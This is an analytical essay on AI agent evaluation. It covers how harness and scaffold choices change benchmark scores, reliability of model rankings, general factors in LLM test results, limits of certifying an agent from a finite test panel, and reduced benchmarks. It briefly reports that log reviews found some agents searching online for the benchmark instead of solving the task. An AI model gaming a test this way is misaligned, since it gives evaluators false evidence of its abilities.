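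OpenAI had earlier found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while using about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI was testing its own model and had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra support its explanation.

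OpenAI and ARC Prize disagree about which harness to prefer. OpenAI argues that it trains and deploys its models to reuse their earlier reasoning, so a test without that feature doesn't represent real use. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games through a minimal interface, and wants a common one so that it can compare models from different developers. ARC Prize now reports both results. The Provider Adapter result is more relevant to a customer who will use Astra with OpenAI's features, and the Standard result is more relevant to a comparison between developers. Even the Standard harness is a scaffold, though, since it determines what the model sees and how its notes carry over.

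Mixing the two can badly distort a comparison. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although Astra's figure came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. When both use the Standard harness, Astra leads by about 55 points instead of 92.

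### Scaffold effects in other agent tests

Before 2025, few evaluations compared models in the same scaffold. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL; Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) uses nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. Earlier work had tested four or more of its models in the same scaffold on only two of these benchmarks. HAL runs different models and scaffolds on common infrastructure. Its first round covered nine models in 21,730 runs and cost about $40,000.

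Kapoor and colleagues also used language models to inspect the logs. Some agents had searched for the benchmark online instead of solving the task. One customer-service scaffold had leaked test data to the agent, so they excluded that scaffold's results. Chojecki's formal core would count a pass from leaked data the same as any other pass.

A model's score can vary widely between scaffolds. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites swings of up to nearly 48 percentage points for a single model on HAL's small version of SWE-bench Verified. On SWE-bench Pro, it reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 per cent in SEAL, a standardised scaffold, and 55.4 per cent in Claude Code.

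The 48-point swing is an extreme case. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) finds a median difference of 15.6 points between a model's best and worst results, among models entered on a SWE-bench leaderboard with at least two scaffolds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 tasks, depending on which of nine scaffolds it used. When a team resubmitted the same scaffold and model, the results typically differed by 5.4 points, so noise alone probably doesn't explain the spread.

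The analysis also estimates separate effects for scaffolds, which span 37.6 points, and for models, which span 47.9. The fit is very close (R² = 0.989), but this is weak evidence because the equation uses 16 adjustable numbers to match 20 results. Teams also put different amounts of effort into their submissions and may tune a scaffold for one model. *Coding Agents Have Converged* therefore treats the estimates as associations rather than causal effects.

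A controlled experiment avoids these problems by changing only the scaffold. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models in all four scaffolds supplied with τ-bench, a test of simulated customer service, on the same 15 retail tasks. GPT-4o's score varied by up to 0.267, or four tasks out of 15. But the noise from running each task only once was 0.133, or two tasks, so the experiment can't measure the effect precisely. The react scaffold was the worst for all three models, which would happen about one time in sixteen for any one of the four scaffolds if they made no difference.

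### Separating the model from the scaffold

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, treat the scaffold as a source of measurement error when the aim is to rank models. They use generalizability theory, an extension of classical test theory that Cronbach helped to develop. It divides the variation in scores among models, tasks, scaffolds and the interactions between them. The reliability of a ranking of models on one benchmark is

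σ_M² / (σ_M² + σ_IM²/n_i + σ_MA²/n_a + σ_e²/(n_i n_a))

Here n_i is the number of tasks and n_a is the number of scaffolds. σ_M² is the variance from differences between models that persist across tasks and scaffolds. σ_IM² is the variance from some models being better suited to particular tasks, σ_MA² is the same for particular scaffolds, and σ_e² is the unexplained variance. The formula leaves out any scaffold effect that helps every model equally, because it doesn't change the ranking.

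Adding tasks reduces every error term except σ_MA²/n_a. Suppose σ_M² and σ_MA² are both 1. With one scaffold, even an unlimited number of tasks can't raise the reliability above 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. Two scaffolds raise the limit to 0.67 and four raise it to 0.8.

Hardy and colleagues applied the method to 30,859 runs from 22 benchmarks, mostly from HAL. They counted a language model run at two levels of reasoning effort as two models. Rankings of complete systems (a model with its scaffold) had a reliability between 0.94 and 0.99. Rankings of the models alone had a reliability between 0.15 and 0.84, depending on the benchmark. Adding unlimited similar tasks would have raised these figures by at most 0.10.

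They also measured how well two scaffolds agree on the ranking of models, and found values from 0.15 to 0.85. In some cases, a different scaffold changed which tasks a model solved without improving its total. An agent leaderboard can therefore help a buyer choose a system even if it doesn't reliably show which model is better.

The estimates for some benchmarks rest on little direct evidence. Each benchmark in HAL has only two or three scaffolds. USACO, a set of programming competition problems, has 13 AI models but only 14 pairs of model and scaffold, so just one model ran in both scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues therefore also fit one statistical model to all nine HAL benchmarks, so that the estimates draw on the AI models and scaffolds the benchmarks share.

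The variance that persists across scaffolds reflects "competence rather than scaffolding" much more closely than Chojecki's gap does. An evaluator can estimate it only by testing several models in several scaffolds, and the estimate holds for scaffolds similar to those tested.

The same method roughly indicates how general an agent's performance is. For a ranking across many kinds of agent task, Hardy and colleagues project a reliability of about 0.44 from one benchmark and 0.75 from the same number of tasks spread over nine benchmarks. Because their reliability coefficient is a squared correlation, a model's score on one benchmark would correlate at about √0.44 = 0.66 with its general standing across agent tests of this kind.

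### General factors in AI scores

Two studies from 2023 found different numbers of factors behind correlations like these. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) analysed the results of 29 language models on HELM, a broad collection of benchmarks, and found three factors: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Comprehension explained the largest share of the common variance, at 33 per cent.

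*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) used 12 tests and found a strong general factor. A single factor did not fit the data well, so the final model included a second, smaller factor for subject knowledge, reading and writing. The average loading on the general factor was 0.81. Squaring a test's loading gives the share of its variance that the factor explains, and the general factor explained 65.6 per cent of the variance overall.

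These findings can be reconciled because correlated factors can have a more general factor above them, as g is above the broad abilities in CHC theory. Kearns reports that the comprehension factor in the HELM study correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling.

Later studies have mostly found one dominant dimension. In *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024), one component explains 75 per cent of the variation across eight kinds of Danish-language test. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) uses Artificial Analysis data on 156 models and ten benchmarks. One factor explains 75 per cent of the variance, and every benchmark has a loading above 0.76 on that factor. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90 per cent for 19 models on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and coding.

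These percentages don't show that the general factor is growing. Some of the studies used principal component analysis, which does not separate the variance that tests share from the variance specific to each test, and so tends to give a higher figure than factor analysis. If n tests all correlate with one another at r, the first component explains

(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

of the variance. The 12 tests in the 2023 study had an average correlation of 0.73, so this formula gives about 75 per cent for the same data that produced 65.6 per cent in the factor analysis.

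The 90 per cent figure also depends on the choice of tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a correlation of only 0.04 between the coding test HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test that was not among the five. Replacing one benchmark with another could therefore have lowered the figure considerably. The estimate is also uncertain because it is based on only 19 models.

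### Ability or scale of training?

A strong general factor could mean that some models have more of a general ability, or that their developers trained them on a larger scale. The subtitle of the 2023 study with 12 tests is a question about whether its factor indicates general intelligence or achievement. Achievement here means what a system has already learned, not its capacity to deal with something new.

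The mix of models in a sample can produce a general factor by itself. Suppose half the models are old and half are new, and coding and legal skill are unrelated within each generation. If the new models average four within-generation standard deviations higher on both skills, the two correlate at 0.8 in the whole sample. An analyst would find a strong common factor, even though coding skill doesn't predict legal skill within either generation.

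Evidence is mixed on how much model size explains the factors found in test scores. Kearns notes that the comprehension factor in the HELM study correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), so size explained about half of that factor's variance. In the study with 12 tests, size explained only 25 per cent of the variance in the general factor. If size affects those tests only through the general factor, removing its influence would lower a typical correlation between two of them only from 0.73 to about 0.68.

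This doesn't rule out Sühr and colleagues' suggestion that computing power causes the correlations. The computing power used in training depends on the amount of data as well as the number of parameters, and developers can train models of equal size on very different amounts of data. A better test would compare models trained with the same computing power but on different data or with different methods, and measure how much of the factor remained.

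*The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) rejects the comparison with human g. It attributes any general factor in language models to their architecture, correlations in the training data, sensitivity to prompts and the way they divide text into tokens. It presents this as a theorem but gives no derivation and no measurements of the four influences. Even if the list is right, any general ability has causes, so naming them doesn't show that the ability is absent.

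A general factor also can't replace the minimum scores that Chojecki requires for AAI-3. None of the five benchmarks behind the 90 per cent figure tests whether a model remembers anything from one day to the next. GPT-5's zero for memory storage would therefore not affect its score on that factor, but an agent with the same weakness would fail the delayed-recall gate.

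## What a finite set of tests can certify

In the moduli paper, Chojecki argues that strong results on a finite panel of batteries certify an agent's performance on every possible battery, provided that no battery lies too far from the panel. He compares this to students who prepare for a mathematics olympiad with past papers and learn the reasoning they need for new problems. If he is right, an evaluator has little reason to worry about which tests are on the panel. His claim is bolder because it does not assume that a single general factor accounts for all of an agent's results. With such a factor, a short test would be enough to predict the agent's score on every other test.

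### The distance between two sets of results

The argument starts with a distance between two pairs, where each pair consists of a battery and an agent's results on it:

d = α W₁ + β Σ |τ(t) − τ′(t)| + γ (distance between resource rays)

The evaluator chooses the positive weights α, β and γ. The middle term adds up the task-by-task differences between the two batteries' transformed thresholds. The last term compares the proportions in which the agent used time, tokens and money.

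W₁ is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of results, with scores converted to percentiles. It is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. For example, an agent might score 0.6 on every run of one task, while on another it scores 0.6 on half its runs and 0.8 on the rest. Half of the probability has to move by 0.2, so the distance is 0.1.

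Chojecki calls a score regular if it is Lipschitz in this distance, with the same multiple L for every pair:

|Φ(first pair) − Φ(second pair)| ≤ L × d

We can check this on agents A and B, whose scores on the four-task battery never vary. We set α to 1, give both agents the same resources, and take percentiles from a reference population whose scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, so that percentiles equal scores. The distance between the two agents' results, summed across tasks, is 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.9, but their mean scores differ by only 0.025. L = 1/4 is enough for the mean score on a four-task battery, but the same L has to work for a one-task battery, so it must be at least 1. With L = 1, the condition allows the mean scores to differ by up to 0.9, far more than the actual 0.025.

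The reference population corrects Chojecki's definition, which takes percentiles within the agent's own scores. Under that definition, average quality isn't regular. For example, two agents might attempt a single task with a threshold of 0.5. One agent's scores spread evenly from 0 to 1. The other scores between 0.4 and 0.5 on half its runs and between 0.9 and 1 on the rest. Both pass half the time, and their percentiles have the same distribution, so with equal resources the distance between them is 0. Their average scores are 0.5 and 0.7, and no value of L allows a gap of 0.2 at a distance of 0.

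### The certification bound

Suppose a score is regular and an agent beats the required level by a margin m on every panel battery. If an untested battery, together with the agent's results on it, lies within distance d of one of the panel pairs, the score can have fallen by at most L × d. Therefore

score on the untested battery ≥ required level + m − L × d

With L = 2, d = 0.05 and m = 0.15, the score can fall by at most 0.10, so the agent is certain to exceed the level by at least 0.05. If the level is 0.70, the agent has scored at least 0.85 on the panel and will score at least 0.75 on the untested battery. The certificate holds up to a distance of 0.15/2 = 0.075.

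Chojecki states a weaker bound, the required level minus 2Lδ, where δ is the greatest distance of any battery from the panel. In the example, this guarantees a score of only 0.50. His bound omits the margin, so it is always below the required level. The factor of two may come from a different proof, in which two scoring rules each contribute an error of Lδ.

Even the stronger bound is useful only if L is small. For the AAI-Index with a floor of 0.01 under each axis, Chojecki's formula gives L = 100 when α is 1 and each axis has a Lipschitz constant of 1. A margin of 0.15 then covers a distance of only 0.0015.

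### What the determinacy theorem proves

Chojecki derives the certification rule from what he calls a determinacy theorem. If two regular scoring rules agree on a dense set of simple pairs, they agree on every pair. The simple pairs have thresholds that are fractions and results that take finitely many values. A set is dense if every pair has members of the set as close to it as we like, just as every number has fractions as close to it as we like.

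To prove this, we take any pair and a sequence of simple pairs that converges to it. Because both rules are regular, each rule's scores on the sequence converge to its score on the original pair. The two rules give identical scores on every pair in the sequence, so they also agree on the original pair.

The theorem is correct, but it concerns only scoring rules. If two continuous scoring rules agree on a dense catalogue of simple pairs, they agree everywhere, so the catalogue could fix how an evaluator scores any set of results. Chojecki suggests using it to calibrate a score. It can't be used to predict an agent's results on a battery the agent has not taken. The catalogue is also infinite, and no finite part of it is dense.

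A second version of the theorem assumes a weaker kind of continuity instead of regularity, but it also compares two scoring rules. Neither theorem is about how agents learn, so neither establishes that an agent learns general reasoning from the panel, as the olympiad students do.

### The distance depends on the missing results

The certification bound concerns a single agent, but applying it requires knowing the agent's results on the untested battery, because the distance compares those results with the agent's results on the panel. An evaluator who already has the battery results can calculate the score directly.

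Suppose a developer trains an agent on the four tasks of a panel battery, and the agent scores 0.85 on each. On four similar tasks that it has never seen, it scores 0.10 on each. This doesn't violate the bound, because the two sets of results differ by a total of 4 × 0.75 = 3, so the untested battery is not within 0.05 of the panel. But the evaluator could discover this only by running the agent on the new tasks.

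The circularity is more direct with Chojecki's percentiles. When scores vary continuously, each transformed threshold is one minus the agent's pass rate on that task, so the middle term of the distance adds up the differences in pass rates. If β is 1, knowing that two pairs are within 0.05 of each other means knowing that the agent's pass rates differ by at most 0.05 in total across all tasks. Taking the percentiles from a reference population would remove this problem from the thresholds, but computing W₁ would still require the agent's results.

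### Too many batteries to cover

Also, no finite panel comes close to every battery. Chojecki divides his moduli space, the set of all batteries with equivalent ones counted as one, into separate strata. Batteries with different numbers of tasks or families belong to different strata. The Wasserstein distance is undefined between a distribution of four scores and a distribution of five. Because a battery can have any number of tasks, a finite panel leaves almost all the strata without a test.

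Even if we join the strata by treating a missing task as one with a threshold of 0, a battery larger than any on the panel can still be far from all of them. If the largest battery on the panel has 50 tasks, a battery with 51 tasks and thresholds of 0.55 is at least 0.55β away from every battery on the panel, and one with 150 tasks and the same thresholds is at least 55β away.

Covering a single stratum is impractical too. Dividing each threshold's range into steps of 0.1 gives ten billion (10¹⁰) cells for a battery of ten tasks. Running a panel with one battery in each cell would take more than 300 years at one battery a second. The grid is also too coarse for the earlier example, because thresholds that differ by 0.05 on each of ten tasks differ by 0.5 in total. With β at 1, keeping the total difference within 0.05 requires at least 36 quadrillion batteries. If all ten tasks belong to one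 family and are interchangeable, the minimum falls to ten billion.

These counts cover only the thresholds. The panel would also need to cover the ways scores on ten tasks can vary together and the resources an agent might use, which have no upper limit unless the evaluator sets a budget.

### An assumption that would make certification work

Chojecki comes closest to a reply in *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, where he restates the claim for a region of the space and assumes that a given agent's score changes gradually from one battery to another. This is the right kind of assumption because it concerns the agent. But he still calculates the distance between batteries from distributions of scores, so an evaluator can't measure it in advance.

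To make certification work, we need a distance D that depends only on the tasks, such as the number of renamed fields on a website or the number of steps in a job. We also need to assume that, for the agent under test,

|score on battery 1 − score on battery 2| ≤ L × D(battery 1, battery 2)

The certification bound then follows as before, with D in place of d. An evaluator can check the assumption by withholding some batteries from the panel and comparing the agent's scores on them with its scores on the nearest panel batteries. If renaming one label on a web form lowers an agent's score from 0.9 to 0.6, then L is at least 0.3 per renamed label, and a margin of 0.15 is too small to cover one renamed label. Such checks can show that a proposed value of L is too small, but they can't establish that it holds for every battery.

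A weaker certificate doesn't require a distance. An evaluator can define a population of batteries, such as all the versions of a website that a generator can produce, and draw batteries from it at random. If an agent reaches the required level on each of 59 random batteries, we can be 95 per cent confident that it would do so on at least 95 per cent of the population, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. This assumes that the evaluator measures each score accurately, and it doesn't apply to batteries outside the population.

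### Sampling error

Each score on the panel is itself an estimate from a limited number of runs. Chojecki gives a bound on the error for his tractable instance, the average utility minus penalties for dispersion and cost. With n seeds for each of |T| tasks, the error exceeds

L √(C log(2/p) / (n|T|)) + λK/√n

with a probability of at most p. Here L is the steepest slope of the utility, λ is the weight of the dispersion penalty, and C and K are constants.

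The first part shrinks as the evaluator adds seeds or tasks, but the second shrinks only with seeds. Suppose the two parts are 1/√(n|T|) and 0.5/√n. With 20 tasks and 25 seeds each, the bound is 0.045 + 0.100 = 0.145. Quadrupling the number of runs by using 80 tasks reduces the bound to 0.122, while doing so by using 100 seeds per task reduces it to 0.072.

The dispersion part is larger than it needs to be because the proof leaves out the number of tasks in each family. A family's mean averages n runs of every task in that family, so if the smallest family has f tasks, the dispersion part can be reduced to λK/√(nf). Adding tasks to every family then reduces both parts. With five tasks in each family, the dispersion part falls from 0.100 to 0.045.

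Neither version of the bound includes the error from the choice of tasks, because both apply only to the tasks in the battery. Suppose an agent can do 60 per cent of all web tasks and always gets the same result on the same task. If it is tested on 20 tasks chosen at random, running more seeds will never change its score, so the sampling error that the bound covers is zero. But its score would probably be different on another random selection of 20, with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/20), or about 0.11.

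### Predicting a benchmark from a few questions

Predicting the rest of a single benchmark from a small part of it is much easier than certifying an agent on every battery. In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) estimated accuracy on MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions from only 100 of them. They chose the questions using the published results of three-quarters of a set of 395 language models, and tested the method on the rest.

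One method for estimating a model's score on a large test from 100 questions first fits an item response model, which describes each question by its difficulty and the abilities it requires. The method then sorts similar questions into 100 groups, chooses one question from each, and weights it by the size of its group. After a new model answers these questions, the item response model predicts its chance of success on each of the others. The final estimate combines the weighted results with these predictions.

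The method's average error was about 2 percentage points, and it exceeded 4 points for only one of the 99 test models. For a model with 60 per cent accuracy, a random sample of 100 questions would have an average error of about 3.9 points, and halving that would take almost 400 questions. The method therefore saves about three-quarters of the questions a random sample would need. In 2025, Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues published another small benchmark of this kind, metabench, which covers reasoning and knowledge.

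An evaluator can also choose each question based on the earlier answers, as computerised examinations for people do. An adaptive test needs fewer questions because it chooses ones that the agent has a nearly even chance of answering correctly, which provide the most information about its ability. In the logistic model, a question with discrimination *a* and a chance of success *p* provides *a*²*p*(1 − *p*) units of information, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one over the square root of the total. With a discrimination of 1.5, reducing the standard error to 0.3 takes 20 questions that the agent has an even chance of answering correctly, or 55 that it would get right 90 per cent of the time.

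*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) applies this method to language models and reports ability instead of accuracy. The method may also reduce the effect of wrongly marked questions, since these often discriminate poorly. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) finds that adaptive testing remains effective on safety benchmarks whose questions vary widely. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) extends adaptive testing to continuous scores.

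Careful selection may matter less than these results suggest. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 prediction methods on 19 benchmarks. Most did worse than simply taking a random sample of questions and using regression to predict the other results. All the methods relied on the model being tested being similar to the models used to develop them. When it was stronger than those models, the methods became much less accurate, and few beat the plain average of a random sample. The paper's own method consistently beat that average even for stronger models, though only modestly.

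Maia Polo and colleagues tested their method on more recent models and found little loss of accuracy, but the newest of those models had come out within about three weeks of one another. They still expected larger errors after a rapid rise in capability, or for models that fail simple questions but answer complicated ones. They also tested 40 models specialised in fields such as biology and finance. Their item response method did only slightly worse on these, while a simpler method, based on which earlier models had answered each question correctly, did considerably worse.

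### Smaller benchmarks for agents

Agent benchmarks have fewer tasks to spare, and each task costs more to run. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports a median cost of $163 for a full run of the 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified. Its method keeps only tasks that 30 to 70 per cent of earlier agents passed, because tasks that nearly every agent passes or fails do little to show which agent is better.

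He selected tasks using one group of agents and checked the ranking on others, including agents with an unfamiliar scaffold and agents submitted later. The last two columns of the table give the correlation between the rankings from the reduced and full benchmarks.

| Benchmark | All tasks | Tasks kept | New scaffolds | Later agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 39 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
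| GAIA | 165 | 82 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| SWE-bench Verified (small version) | 50 | 21 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 28 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 15 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 | 95 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| USACO | 307 | 93 | – | 0.95 |

These correlations are inflated because the full score includes the tasks in the reduced set. Even if agents' results on different tasks were unrelated, scores on 39 of 89 equally variable tasks would correlate with the full score at about √(39/89) = 0.66, though the observed correlations are well above that. Random subsets of the same size often did nearly as well on average, but one random subset of Online Mind2Web gave a correlation of only 0.54.

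Predictions of the scores themselves were less reliable. With the best selection method for each benchmark, predicted scores explained 90 per cent of the variation in actual scores when Ndzomga left out one agent at a time, but only 65 per cent when he left out a whole scaffold. On Online Mind2Web with a new scaffold, the predictions were worse than giving every agent the average score. This is a serious limitation for certification, which depends on whether an agent reaches a fixed level, not whether it beats other agents.

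The method fails on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, where only four of the 65 tasks fall within the range. It also needs full-benchmark results from five to ten agents to start, and from about fifteen to give stable results. A sudden jump in capability can make the selected tasks too easy, so Ndzomga recommends occasionally running the full benchmark.

### Predicting results on other benchmarks

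Panels can also help predict results on separate tests. *SimBA* (2025) finds that scores on a few representative datasets can predict a model's scores on the rest of a collection, although each additional dataset helps less. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts scores for 27 newly released models, using only data from before each model's release and a few of that model's own scores. The median error is 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

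Part of that improvement is automatic, because the calculation counts each known score as a prediction with no error. If a model has 21 scores and ten are known, ten errors are zero, and the median error is the smallest of the other eleven. The median therefore doesn't measure how far a typical prediction is from the true score.

Hardy and colleagues estimated model ability from HAL's nine benchmarks, adjusting for differences between scaffolds and tasks, and tested whether the estimates carried over to four other agent benchmarks. Their average Kendall correlation with the rankings on those four was 0.79, compared with 0.46 for the unadjusted average of the nine scores. Three of the four comparisons involved only six or seven models, so the margins of error are wide.

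A varied panel can also be fairly cheap. Hardy and colleagues project that about 14 tasks from each of the nine benchmarks would rank models with a reliability of 0.71 for $8,144, while the full set costs over $47,000. By their formula, it is better to spread a fixed number of tasks over more benchmarks whenever models differ in which benchmarks suit them, assuming that the benchmarks are equally informative and that adding one costs nothing extra.

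A panel designed for ranking may still be a poor choice for certification. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) offers a reduced test of 40 tasks that uses 17 per cent of the runs of the full evaluation. Even random subsets of that size reproduce the full ranking with a Kendall correlation of 0.88, which means that, without ties, they order about 94 per cent of pairs of systems as the full evaluation does. At least 95 per cent of the systems pass each of 28 tasks in the full evaluation, and 26 of those test whether an agent resists unsafe pressure or reports misconduct. These tasks contribute little to a ranking, and Ndzomga's filter would remove all 28, so a new agent could fail every one of them and still rank first.
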